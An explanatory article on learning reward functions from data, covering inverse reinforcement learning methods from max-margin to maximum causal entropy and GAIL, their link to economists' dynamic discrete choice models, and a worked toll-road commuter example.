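# Learning an Unknown and Changing Reward Function from Data

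## What it means to learn a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns, by trial and error, to make sequences of decisions that earn a high total of some numerical reward. In chess, the designer can specify the whole goal by giving the program 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Most goals are harder to specify, and some are not the designer's to specify because they belong to the person whose behaviour the designer is studying. Reward learning tries to recover such a reward from data, usually from what people do or from which of two outcomes they prefer. One branch of it, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), reverses the usual problem by starting with behaviour and looking for a reward that the behaviour would serve.

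### States, actions and values

Nearly all of this work models sequential choice as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts: states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition probability P(s′ | s, u) is the chance that taking action u in state s leads to state s′. It doesn't depend on anything that happened earlier, hence the name "Markov." The reward function R(s, u) assigns a number to each action in each state. A policy, π(u | s), gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

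An agent that follows a policy collects a string of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The return adds them up, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps from now adds 7.29 to the return. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. There is also a mathematical reason to discount. If γ is below 1 and the rewards stay within fixed limits, the return is finite even when the task never ends (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026).

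Reward is immediate, and the point of a good move often is not. Every move in a chess game except the last earns zero, yet being a queen up is plainly a good position. Value functions capture this. The state-value V(s) is the return an agent can expect from state s onwards under a given policy. The action-value, or Q-function, Q(s, u), is the return it can expect if it first takes u and follows the policy after that. The Bellman equation ties the two together:

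Q(s, u) = R(s, u) + γ × (the average of V(s′) over the states s′ that may come next)

Once it has a reward, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm repeats four steps: observe the state, act, observe the reward and the next state, and improve the policy. Q-learning, for example, keeps a table of estimated Q-values and after each step moves one entry a fraction α of the way towards a new estimate, Q(s, u) ← Q(s, u) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, u′) − Q(s, u)], where the maximum is over the actions u′ available in the next state. The algorithm usually takes the action that currently looks best, but occasionally takes a random one, since it cannot learn about actions it never tries. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the table converges on the Q-values of the best possible policy if the algorithm keeps trying every action in every state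 and α shrinks slowly enough. The agent then only has to pick the action with the highest entry in each state. Only r, among the terms in the square brackets, carries any information about what the task is, so the algorithm cannot learn the task without it.

### When nobody can write the reward down

A reward function can be missing for two reasons. The first is that a designer wants a machine to do something but cannot express it as a number. Rawat and Rust borrow the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. A person can easily tell a clean table from a dirty one, but a reward function has to assign a number to every arrangement of crumbs, and to side effects such as knocking over a glass. A rough reward function is risky because an optimiser can exploit it in ways the designer never intended. Gammelli and colleagues give this as one reason for having experts demonstrate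 a task instead of writing a reward function for it.

In the other case the reward already exists, in some sense, but it belongs to somebody else. This is the case for economists studying how drivers trade time against money, and for biologists watching an animal forage. Economists call the problem dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust show that its methods have converged on much the same mathematics as those of IRL, which developed separately. An engineer may still accept a reward that is wrong in places if the robot trained on it behaves well, whereas an economist who wants to say whether a new tax leaves people better off needs the reward itself to be right.

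Either way, the stages are the same. The process starts with data, such as recorded trips or human judgements between pairs of outcomes. An analyst then assumes some rule by which the true reward produces such data, and looks for the reward that makes the data most plausible under that rule. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the learned reward as if it were the true one. In practice the last two stages often alternate, because checking a candidate reward means working out what behaviour it would produce and comparing that with the data.

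This works at a large scale. Rawat and Rust describe an IRL system for Google Maps, which they believe to be the largest published application in a real setting. Its developers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24%. Travellers did not have to say how they weighed traffic against distance, hills or scenery, because the developers could infer it from their routes.

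### A commuter and two roads

The same problem fits on the back of an envelope. A commuter drives to work each morning and can take either a toll road, which takes 20 minutes and costs $4, or a free road, which takes 35 minutes. The commuter's reward is minus a for each minute and minus b for each dollar:

R(toll) = −20a − 4b

R(free) = −35a

This MDP has one state (at home) and two actions, and it ends on arrival. There are no future rewards to add, so Q equals the reward. The toll road is the better choice when 15a is greater than 4b, meaning that the commuter values a saved minute at more than about 27 cents, or $16 an hour.

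Suppose a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, so that a minute is worth 40 cents. The toll road then scores −6 and the free road −7. A commuter who always took the better option would never use the free road at all, and real people are not like that. The usual repair is to assume that the observed agent is Boltzmann-rational: it chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of that action's value. Written out, this is the softmax rule:

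P(u | s) = exp(Q(s, u)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, u′)/σ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the available actions u′ and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number σ is the noise scale. With σ = 1, the commuter takes the toll road with probability e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁷), about 73%. The probability is over 99% with σ = 0.2 and 55% with σ = 5. The log odds of taking the toll road are (15a − 4b)/σ, so only the gap between the two roads' values matters, and adding ten points to both leaves the probabilities unchanged. Multiplying a, b and σ by the same number also leaves them unchanged, so analysts often set σ to 1 and let the size of a and b represent how consistent the commuter is.

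Rawat and Rust give two derivations of the softmax rule, each with a different explanation for why the commuter takes the free road on the other 27% of mornings. Economists assume that each road carries an extra reward that changes from day to day and that the observer cannot see (a podcast to finish, a parcel to drop off). If these extras follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, a commuter who picks the best road every morning will appear to the observer to follow the softmax rule exactly. Machine learning researchers usually derive the formula by giving the agent a bonus for entropy, meaning for spreading out its choices. A plainer reading is that the free-road mornings are just mistakes.

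Both accounts give the same probabilities for a single choice like this one, so no amount of data on the commuter's mornings will show which is right. But the answer determines whether an app that imposed the toll road every day would help or harm the commuter. If the free-road mornings are mistakes, the commuter averages 0.73 × (−6) + 0.27 × (−7), or about −6.27, and the app would raise the average slightly, to −6. On the economists' account, the commuter takes the free road only on mornings when it really is better, so the average is log(e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁷), or about −5.69, and the app would lower it to −6.

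### Three things that "dynamic" can mean

So far, a and b have been fixed, and so have the roads. Researchers who study changing environments use the word "dynamic" for several easily confused situations, and "the dynamics" is also the field's usual term for the transition probabilities. The commuter example distinguishes these situations.

The surroundings may change while the reward stays fixed. Roadworks lengthen the toll-road trip from 20 minutes to 30, but the commuter minds each minute and each dollar as much as before. The toll road now scores −8 against the other road's −7, so the share of mornings the commuter takes it falls from 73% to 27%.

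The reward may change while the roads stay the same. In this case, the commuter has taken a pay cut, and b has doubled from 0.5 to 1. The toll road again scores −8 against −7, and its share again falls to 27%.

The trained system may also change the reward. A navigation app trained on the commuter's past choices shows the toll in large red figures each morning, and after some months the commuter cares twice as much about the money. Now b has doubled to 1, and the share is 27%.

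A record of the choices alone would look the same in every case. A record of travel times would reveal the roadworks, but it would not distinguish the pay cut from the app, since a and b end up at the same values in both. Those two cases differ in what caused the change, and an app that learns from the commuter is part of the cause.

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that adapt to change without retraining. It puts a time index on every component of the decision process, so the transition probabilities and the reward can each differ from one step to the next. Run and Ding also distinguish gradual change from abrupt change, and one-way change from change in which an old regime returns. They stress how change affects the usefulness of old evidence. If a commuter's road slows down, last year's trips still reveal a good deal about the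 commuter's preferences, and trips on the slower road add information because they show the same preferences under new conditions. If the commuter takes a pay cut, last year's trips reflect a reward the commuter no longer has, though they may become useful again if the old salary returns.

A time index alone does not describe the app, because it leaves out what changed the reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) introduces the Dynamic Reward MDP, which replaces the single reward function with a family of functions, R_θ, where θ stands for a person's current preferences. The AI system's actions can influence θ. The same drive can then score −6 under the old θ and −8 under the new one, and more data can no longer settle which θ the app should serve.

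Behaviour can also change while the roads and the reward stay the same, because the observed agent is still learning. A commuter new to the city may take the free road for a month before discovering how slow it is. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) call IRL's assumption that the human is roughly optimal from the start a big limitation.

### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

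Behavioural cloning trains a machine to behave like the person without first learning a reward. It treats each recorded pair of state and action as a labelled example and trains a policy to predict the action from the state, as one would train a classifier to label photographs. It is simple, needs no reinforcement learning, and often does well where conditions stay the same.

The weakness of behavioral cloning is that small errors carry the policy into states the expert never visited, where it has no examples to follow, so the errors grow. Gammelli and colleagues compare cloning with inferring a reward, using the example of a robot that learns to cross a city quickly from an expert's routes. Cloning teaches the robot to turn right at a certain junction, while inferring a reward might teach it that the expert prefers roads with high speed limits and few stop signs. That preference could also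 help the robot choose a road at a junction the expert never drove through.

When the roadworks slow the toll road to 30 minutes, a clone of the commuter that has learned "toll road, 73%" still takes it on 73% of mornings. An analyst who has learned a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 puts the new travel time into the formula and gets 27%. Suppose instead that the old roads stay the same and a third opens, which takes 25 minutes and has a $2 toll. The clone has no probability for it. The new road's learned reward is −6, the same as the old toll road's, so the analyst predicts that the commuter will take each of these two roads on 42% of mornings. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues similarly that even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable, whereas the reward still applies and at most needs extending to the new states.

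The clone could have learned how the commuter responds to travel times if they had varied a lot in the past and been part of the state it received, but cloning has trouble with changes that have no precedent. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily and hardly varied the rate, so past behaviour offers little direct guide to what a lower tax would do. Economists instead estimated what Danish households want from a car and computed how they would respond to a tax change. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise total revenue from cars and cut carbon emissions. A similar problem arises in robotics when a simulated four-legged "ant" loses the use of two legs after training. A policy trained to imitate the original gait failed completely. Researchers had also inferred a reward,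 aiming for one that would still work under changed conditions, and training on it produced a new, crawling gait.

How much a learned reward improves on cloning depends on the data it was learned from. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) compared the approaches on small random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method received 100 expert demonstrations and was scored by its largest loss of true reward across 1,000 new sets of transition probabilities. The loss was about 0.15 for cloning from a single environment and about 0.03 for rewards learned across ten suitably varied environments. But it was 0.18, slightly worse than cloning, for a reward learned from a single environment, and only 0.05 for an imitation method that trained on varied environments without inferring a reward.

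Much of the benefit in that experiment therefore came from the variety of the demonstrations, and inferring a reward added to it. With a less even mix of training environments, the margin was even smaller. Cloning lost 20 and a reward learned by visiting each environment in turn lost 19.6, though choosing the most informative environments reduced the loss to about 13. IRL began from the idea that the reward is the most succinct and transferable description of a task. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that more than one reward fits the same behaviour, and that rewards that agree in the old environment can disagree in the new one, which explains these numbers.

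## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Several rewards can fit the same behaviour, so any inference method needs a rule for choosing among them. The classical methods, which date from 2000 to 2010, differ in that rule and in how much error they tolerate in the observed agent's behaviour. Each new method fixed a fault in earlier ones. The last, maximum causal entropy, is still the usual starting point for newer work.

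### Beating every alternative by a margin

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its modern form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the observed agent acts optimally and asked which rewards would make its policy optimal. If the reward depends only on the state, the agent's choice u* is optimal when no other action leads, on average, to better states. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition, which must hold for every state s and action u:

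Σ P(s′ | s, u*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, u) V(s′)

The sums are over the possible next states s′, and V is the value of following the observed policy. For a fixed policy and known transition probabilities, V is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards. Each condition is therefore a linear inequality in those rewards, and linear programming can handle thousands of them at once.

Many reward functions satisfy these inequalities, including one that is zero everywhere, since it makes every policy optimal. To choose among them, Ng and Russell looked for the reward function under which the agent's action is better than the next-best action by the largest total margin, with a penalty that keeps the reward at zero in most states.

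This method can't explain even the commuter's choices if they vary. Suppose the record covers 100 mornings, with the toll road on 80 of them and the free road on 20. If every choice was optimal, then 15a is at least 4b (from the toll-road mornings) and at most 4b (from the others). Both hold only if the commuter is exactly indifferent between the roads, which doesn't explain the 80 to 20 split. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) make the same criticism of margin methods in general. Often no single reward makes the observed behaviour both optimal and clearly better than everything else, because people make mistakes and because the model leaves out things they care about.

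### Matching what the expert accumulates

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sought a policy that does as well as the expert's, without requiring that the right reward be found. They assumed the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R = w · φ, where φ lists measurable properties of a step, such as a collision or a minute spent, and w holds the unknown weights. The expected return of a policy π is then w · μ(π), where μ(π) is the average discounted total of each feature under that policy.

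A policy with the same feature totals as the expert therefore earns the same return, whatever the weights are. If the two vectors of totals are within a distance ε of each other, the returns differ by at most ε for any weight vector of length 1 or less.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm keeps a list of policies, starting with an arbitrary one. In each round it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the list. It stops when the margin falls below ε. A suitable mixture of the listed policies, which picks one at random at the start of each run, then performs within ε of the expert. The number of demonstrations that suffices grows a little faster than the number of features and doesn't depend on the number of states.

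The commuter's averages are 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 35 = 23 minutes and 0.8 × $4 = $3.20 a morning. The algorithm's list of policies starts with "always take the toll road," which averages 20 minutes and $4. The commuter averages more minutes and fewer dollars than this policy, so the first weights the algorithm finds reward every extra minute in the car. The best policy under these weights is to take the free road every day. Once both policies are on the list, no weights score the commuter's averages above both of them, so the algorithm stops and mixes the two, taking the toll road on 80% of mornings and the free road on 20%.

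It has matched the behaviour perfectly with an absurd reward. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge this, and their guarantee depends only on the totals. As with cloning, we can't use the result to predict what the commuter would do if the toll rose.

### A probability for every reward

Feature matching can reproduce the 20 free-road mornings but offers no account of why they happen. It also gives no indication of how sure anyone should be about the weights. Ramachandran and Amir addressed both faults in 2007 with Bayesian IRL. They assumed a Boltzmann-rational agent, started from a prior probability for each reward, and updated it on the observed choices:

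P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × Π [ exp(Q*(s, u)/σ) / Σ exp(Q*(s, u′)/σ) ]

The product runs over the observed pairs of state and action, and Q* is the value of an action if the agent acts optimally from then on. The result is a posterior, which gives a probability for every candidate reward. Rawat and Rust note that Ng and Russell's margin method is a special case that picks the most probable reward under a prior that favours rewards of zero.

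Suppose the commuter has one of two reward functions, both with σ = 1 and equally likely at first. The first is the earlier one, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, which values a minute at 40 cents and predicts that the commuter takes the toll road on 73% of mornings. The second has a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, which values a minute at 50 cents and predicts 80%. The commuter actually took the toll road on 80 of 100 mornings. That result is about 3.6 times as likely under the second reward function, so its probability rises from 50% to 78%.

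A method that returns one reward would report the 50-cent commuter and ignore the other 22% of the posterior, which can matter. Suppose a new express lane would save 10 more minutes for another $4.50. Using it would raise the 50-cent commuter's reward by 0.2 and lower the 40-cent commuter's by 0.25. An app that maximises the average reward over the posterior would choose the lane, for an expected gain of about 0.1, but an app that guards against the worst fifth of the posterior would not.

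Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the posterior for risk-averse policies of this kind and for active learning, in which the system chooses where the next demonstration starts to learn the most from it. Computation had long been the obstacle to such uses. Ramachandran and Amir's method has to solve the decision problem many times while sampling from the posterior, which limits it to small problems.

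Going from Q-values to rewards is much cheaper, since the Bellman equation gives the reward in one step:

R(s, u) = Q*(s, u) − γ × (the average of max Q*(s′, u′) over the states s′ that may come next)

Bajgar and colleagues therefore learn a distribution over Q-values and derive the rewards from it. They tested the method on problems ranging from small grids to two Atari games, and it is the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels. For states away from the expert's usual path, where uncertainty matters most, they recommend adding data from other sources, such as trial runs of the learned policy.

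### Spreading probability as evenly as the data allow

The Bayesian likelihood has a flaw that appears only when a choice has several steps. It allows for mistakes at every step, but it uses Q*, which is the value of an action if the agent makes no mistakes afterward. Ziebart and colleagues show the effect with three equally good routes from A to B. One leaves A on its own road, and the other two share a first road and then fork. The two roads out of A have equal Q*, so each gets a probability of 50%, and the two routes that share a road get 25% each. On the return trip from B, the probabilities of the same three routes are different from those on the trip out.

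Their maximum entropy IRL assigns probabilities to whole paths instead:

P(path) = exp(θ · f) / Z

Here f holds the path's feature totals, θ holds the reward weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The three equally good routes now each have probability 1/3, in both directions.

The formula comes from feature matching, which is also ambiguous because many distributions over paths can match the same feature totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, give the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and on that trip driving in circles for 136 miles and crossing 12 bridges. The principle of maximum entropy, which Jaynes proposed in 1957, selects the matching distribution that spreads its probability most evenly,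 and that distribution has the exponential form above.

However, an even spread isn't always right. If the two routes beyond the fork differ by only one side street, most drivers would think of them as a single route, but the formula counts them as two and assigns them two-thirds of the traffic.

The path formula suits road maps, where a left turn always leads to the same street. When outcomes depend on chance, it has a more serious problem, because it can favor an option that is worse on average. Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 version multiplies each path's weight by the probability of its chance events. Suppose a driver can take a road that is always worth 0 or a shortcut that is equally likely to be clear, worth 2, or blocked, worth −4. The shortcut is worth −1 on average, but its weight is 0.5e² + 0.5e⁻⁴, or about 3.7, compared with 1 for the road. The model therefore predicts that the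 driver will take the shortcut 79% of the time.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) attributes the bias to the fact that the entropy of whole paths includes the randomness of the environment, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) corrected this by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices, given what it knows at the time. Its model averages the shortcut's outcomes before taking the exponential, and the share of gambles falls to 27%.

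### Deriving the soft Bellman equations

Let μ_obs stand for the feature totals averaged over the demonstrations, and let each run last T steps, from t = 0 to T − 1. Maximum causal entropy IRL looks for the policy that solves this problem:

maximise H(π) = E[ −Σ γᵗ log π(uₜ | sₜ) ]

subject to μ(π) = μ_obs

The expectation E is over runs of the policy π, and the action probabilities in each state must also add up to 1. The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a multiplier to each constraint and add the result to the objective. With θ as the vector of multipliers for the feature totals, this gives the Lagrangian:

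Λ(π, θ) = H(π) + θ · (μ(π) − μ_obs)

Both H and μ are discounted sums over time steps, so they combine into one:

Λ(π, θ) = E[ Σ γᵗ (θ · φ(sₜ, uₜ) − log π(uₜ | sₜ)) ] − θ · μ_obs

The final term doesn't depend on the policy. The rest is the expected return of an agent that receives a reward of θ · φ at each step plus a bonus for unpredictability. The multipliers, introduced to enforce the constraints, therefore act as the weights of a reward function.

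For a given θ, the best policy follows by working backwards from the last step. In state s at that step, the agent chooses probabilities p(u) to maximise Σ p(u) [θ · φ(s, u) − log p(u)]. Setting the derivative for each p(u) to zero, with the probabilities held to a sum of 1, gives log p(u) = θ · φ(s, u) + a constant. So p(u) is proportional to exp(θ · φ(s, u)). Putting this back into the sum gives its maximum, log Σ exp(θ · φ(s, u)), which is the value of being in s at the last step. One step earlier the agent faces the same problem, except that each action also brings the discounted value of the next state. Repeating the argument back to the start gives the soft Bellman equations and the policy that goes with them:

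Q(s, u) = θ · φ(s, u) + γ × (the average of V(s′) over the states s′ that may come next)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, u)

π(u | s) = exp(Q(s, u) − V(s))

With a fixed number of steps, Q, V and π also depend on the time t, but the notation omits it. The policy is the softmax rule with σ = 1. These equations take the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of Q, where ordinary planning would take the maximum of Q. This "soft" maximum is never below the true maximum, and it rises with the number of good options. For two options that are each worth 0, the soft maximum is log 2, or about 0.69.

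It remains to find θ. Let g(θ) be the largest value that Λ can reach for a given θ. For any single policy Λ is linear in θ, so g is the maximum of many linear functions, which makes it convex: a search that keeps going downhill can't get stuck in a false minimum. The slope of g is μ(π) − μ_obs, evaluated at the softmax policy for that θ. (The policy changes with θ too, but it is already at its best, so a small change in it has no first-order effect.) A step of size α downhill is therefore

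θ ← θ + α(μ_obs − μ(π))

or observed minus predicted feature totals. The steps stop when the totals match, which is the constraint the problem began with.

Gleave and Toyer show that, given enough data, the same step also maximises the likelihood of the observed choices. Under this interpretation, an analyst can replace θ · φ with a neural network, though the entropy argument then no longer applies.

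Ziebart and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the original, linear case. Among all predictions, the policy with the highest causal entropy has the smallest worst-case log loss over every behaviour consistent with the observed totals. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to the actual choices.

### Backward pass, forward pass, update

The algorithm starts from some guess at θ and repeats three steps:

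1. Backward pass: solve the soft Bellman equations from the last time step to the first, which gives the policy for the current θ.
2. Forward pass: start from the initial state and push probability through the policy and the transition probabilities, recording how often each state and action should occur. Multiplying these frequencies by the features gives the predicted totals.
3. Update: move θ by α times the observed minus the predicted totals.

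When each of the three routes from A to B has a total reward of 0, the backward pass gives the fork a value of log 2, or about 0.69. At A, the road to the fork therefore has a Q of 0.69 and the direct road has a Q of 0, so the probability of taking the road to the fork is 2/(2 + 1), or two-thirds. The forward pass sends this probability to the fork and half of it down each branch. Each route ends up with a probability of one-third, as it should, because the value at A depends on how many good routes lie ahead.

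The two passes avoid listing all the paths, whose number grows exponentially with the length of the trip. But they require known transition probabilities and few enough states to go through one at a time, and the algorithm has to repeat both passes after every change to θ.

Ziebart and colleagues compared the maximum causal entropy method with a margin method on a simulated helicopter. The demonstrations were five 100-step runs of a controller designed to hover, with noise in its actions. The margin method learned a poor controller, because behaviour like the noisy runs was not optimal under any cost function. The controller trained on the maximum causal entropy reward did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true costs, and often better.

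### The same model in economics

Economists had been solving nearly the same equations since Rust's work on dynamic discrete choice in 1987. The unseen Gumbel extras in their model produce both the softmax rule and the soft value. If the extras have mean zero and σ = 1, the expected maximum over actions u of Q(s, u) plus its extra is exactly log Σ exp Q(s, u), which is V(s). In the economists' model, the commuter's average of −5.69 is therefore the soft value of being at home with two roads to choose from.

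van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, describe the entropy bonus and the unseen extras as formulations of a single structural model, since both lead to a softmax policy and a soft Bellman equation.

The algorithms also correspond. Rust's nested fixed point method adjusts the parameters in an outer loop to raise the likelihood. For each setting of the parameters, an inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation, as the backward pass does.

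Economists also found ways to avoid solving the decision problem again for every trial value of the parameters. Under the softmax rule, the log odds of two actions equal the difference between their Q-values. In 1993, Hotz and Miller estimated choice probabilities directly from the data and used this relation to work back to the reward. Rawat and Rust point out that errors in the estimated probabilities carry over into the reward. Later versions alternate between the two steps and, if they converge, match the precision of Rust's method with less computation.

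IRL researchers have mostly worked on making rewards flexible, while economists have worked on how far to trust the estimates. Van der Laan and colleagues try to do both by giving confidence intervals for quantities that depend on the reward, such as the return from an alternative policy, even when the reward has no fixed formula.

### Twenty-five taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and his colleagues developed maximum entropy IRL to predict the routes that drivers choose. Travel time alone would probably have predicted these routes poorly. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* cites an earlier study of 102 drivers, in which only 35% of 2,517 routes were the fastest according to a popular route planner.

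The group collected GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They modelled the road network around Pittsburgh as an MDP with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions between segments as actions. They described each path with 22 features, which counted its miles by road type, speed and number of lanes, and its turns by sharpness. They used one set of weights for all the drivers. After discarding trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, the group trained on 20% of the rest and tested on the other 7,403. Each model predicted a trip's route from its start and end points.

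| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Softmax on Q*, as in Bayesian IRL | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The methods rank in the order in which researchers repaired them, but the gains are uneven. Learning a reward matches 3 to 6 percentage points more of the distance driven than assuming that drivers want the fastest route. Moving from the Bayesian likelihood to maximum entropy adds only 1.5 points. That difference is clearer in the average log probability of the drivers' real paths, which rose from −7.91 to −6.85, making the typical path almost three times as likely under the model.

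In the companion paper, Ziebart and colleagues trained on 80% of the trips and added the time of day, live traffic reports and a separate adjustable weight for each road segment. The matched distance rose to 82.6%, compared with 72.5% for travel time. The model also predicted 93.2% of the driver's next turns, compared with 86.2% for the best model based on the frequency of past turns. It is unclear how much of the improvement over the earlier 78.79% came from the extra data and how much from the extra features, since both changed at once.

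### A commuter who likes tolls

The commuter's problem has one state and one step, so the backward pass is just the softmax rule and the forward pass is an average. Take minus the minutes and minus the dollars as the features, so that the weights are a and b. Starting from a = b = 0, the model has no preference between the roads and predicts 27.5 minutes and $2.00 a morning. The record shows 23 minutes and $3.20. Observed minus predicted is −23 + 27.5 = 4.5 for minutes and −3.20 + 2.00 = −1.20 for dollars. The model has the commuter spending too long in the car, so a goes up. It also has the commuter paying too little in tolls, so b goes down. With α = 0.01, the search goes like this:

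| | a | b | Toll-road share | Minutes | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 50% | 27.5 | 2.00 |
| After 1 step | 0.045 | −0.012 | 67% | 24.9 | 2.69 |
| After 2 steps | 0.064 | −0.017 | 74% | 24.0 | 2.95 |
| At the end | 0.086 | −0.023 | 80% | 23.0 | 3.20 |

The search converges only because the commuter sometimes took the free road. If the commuter had taken the toll road on all 100 mornings, the weights would have grown without limit, because no finite difference in value gives a probability of exactly 1. Analysts usually prevent this by penalizing large weights.

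At the end, 15a − 4b is 1.386, the natural logarithm of the observed odds (80 to 20, or 4), so Hotz and Miller's shortcut would have given the same figure in one line of calculation. The predicted minutes and dollars match the record exactly, and by the convexity argument no other weights fit the choices better.

But b was supposed to be the reward the commuter loses with each dollar spent, and it is negative. Paying a dollar in tolls therefore raises the reward as much as saving 16 seconds does. An app trained on this reward would pick the road with the higher toll if two roads were equally fast.

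The entropy principle doesn't solve this problem. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which applies the method to very large populations of interacting agents, justifies the principle as choosing "the least biased explanation of the data." That describes the policy, whose 80% chance of the toll road is the sensible prediction for the next morning, but not the separate values of a and b, because the 100 mornings determine only 15a − 4b. The 50-cent commuter from the Bayesian example, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, dislikes tolls and would have made almost exactly the same choices.

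## Learning rewards with neural networks in large environments

Solving the whole decision problem after every change to θ is practical for a commuter with two roads, but not for a robot arm. An arm with seven joints has at least 14 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, and a grid with only ten points per variable has 10¹⁴ states. Rawat and Rust note that a single sweep of the Bellman equation can take a number of operations proportional to the square of the number of states. The algorithm also needs transition probabilities, which nobody can write down for almonds sliding out of a cup.

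A neural network can compute a reward from raw measurements, without hand-picked features. The update is still observed minus predicted, but with the gradient of the network's output in place of the features. The prediction takes the most computation, and the methods below differ mainly in how they obtain or avoid it.

### Sampling the alternatives

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, start from the path formula of maximum entropy IRL. Its denominator Z adds up exp(R) over all possible paths, which is impossible to do directly for a robot. Importance sampling estimates it from M sampled paths, dividing each by the probability q with which the sampling policy produces it:

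Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(R(path)) / q(path)

The estimate depends heavily on the sampling policy. If we add six to each of the commuter's two rewards, the toll road is worth 0 and the free road −1, so Z = 1 + e⁻¹, or about 1.37. If the samples come from a policy that takes the toll road on only 1% of mornings, there is a 60% chance that 50 samples include no toll-road morning, in which case the estimate is 0.37. If the policy instead takes the toll road 73% of the time, as the softmax rule prescribes for these rewards, every sample contributes exactly Z, so a single sample gives the correct value.

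The best sampling policy is therefore the one that is already optimal for the current reward, and finding it is the expensive step that sampling was supposed to avoid. Guided cost learning improves the two together:

1. Run the current policy on the robot and add the runs to a pool.
2. Update the reward network, raising the reward of the demonstrations and lowering that of the pooled runs in proportion to their importance weights.
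3. Improve the policy a little under the new reward, with a limit on how far it can move.

The policy step fits simple local models to the recorded runs, so it doesn't need the transition probabilities in advance. Finn and colleagues also penalise rewards that fluctuate sharply along a path, because a flexible network can otherwise fit a few demonstrations in many useless ways.

The researchers tested guided cost learning on a PR2 robot with 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task. One task was to place a plate gently in a dish rack. Guided cost learning succeeded every time, while an earlier method that drew all its samples from a fixed distribution never succeeded. A hand-written cost function made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a plate. The other task was to pour almonds into a cup that the robot had to locate by camera. Guided cost learning succeeded in 84.7% of attempts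 and the earlier method in 10%. With a linear reward, guided cost learning failed completely.

The 84.7% success rate came from policies learned alongside the reward for each new cup position. When Finn and colleagues instead reused a finished reward to train a policy for a new position, success fell to 34%, because the reward was accurate only near the paths the robot had sampled while learning it.

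### Training a classifier instead

An engineer who only wants the robot to act like the expert may not need a reward at all. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, showed that if IRL can choose any reward function and reinforcement learning then trains a policy on it, the policy has the same occupancy measure as the expert. This measure, ρ(s, u), is the discounted number of times an agent is in state s and takes action u. Matching it is again feature matching, with a separate feature for every state-action pair.

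An exact match is no use in practice, because most pairs never appear in a finite set of demonstrations and the policy would have to avoid them all. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) instead looks for a policy whose behaviour a classifier cannot distinguish from the expert's. The classifier, or discriminator, outputs D(s, u), the probability that a pair came from the policy. GAIL looks for the policy π and discriminator D that solve

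min over π, max over D: E_π[log D(s, u)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, u))] − λH(π)

where H is the entropy bonus from maximum causal entropy IRL and λ sets its weight. In each round the algorithm runs the policy, takes one gradient step on the discriminator, and takes one limited step on the policy with −log D(s, u) as its reward.

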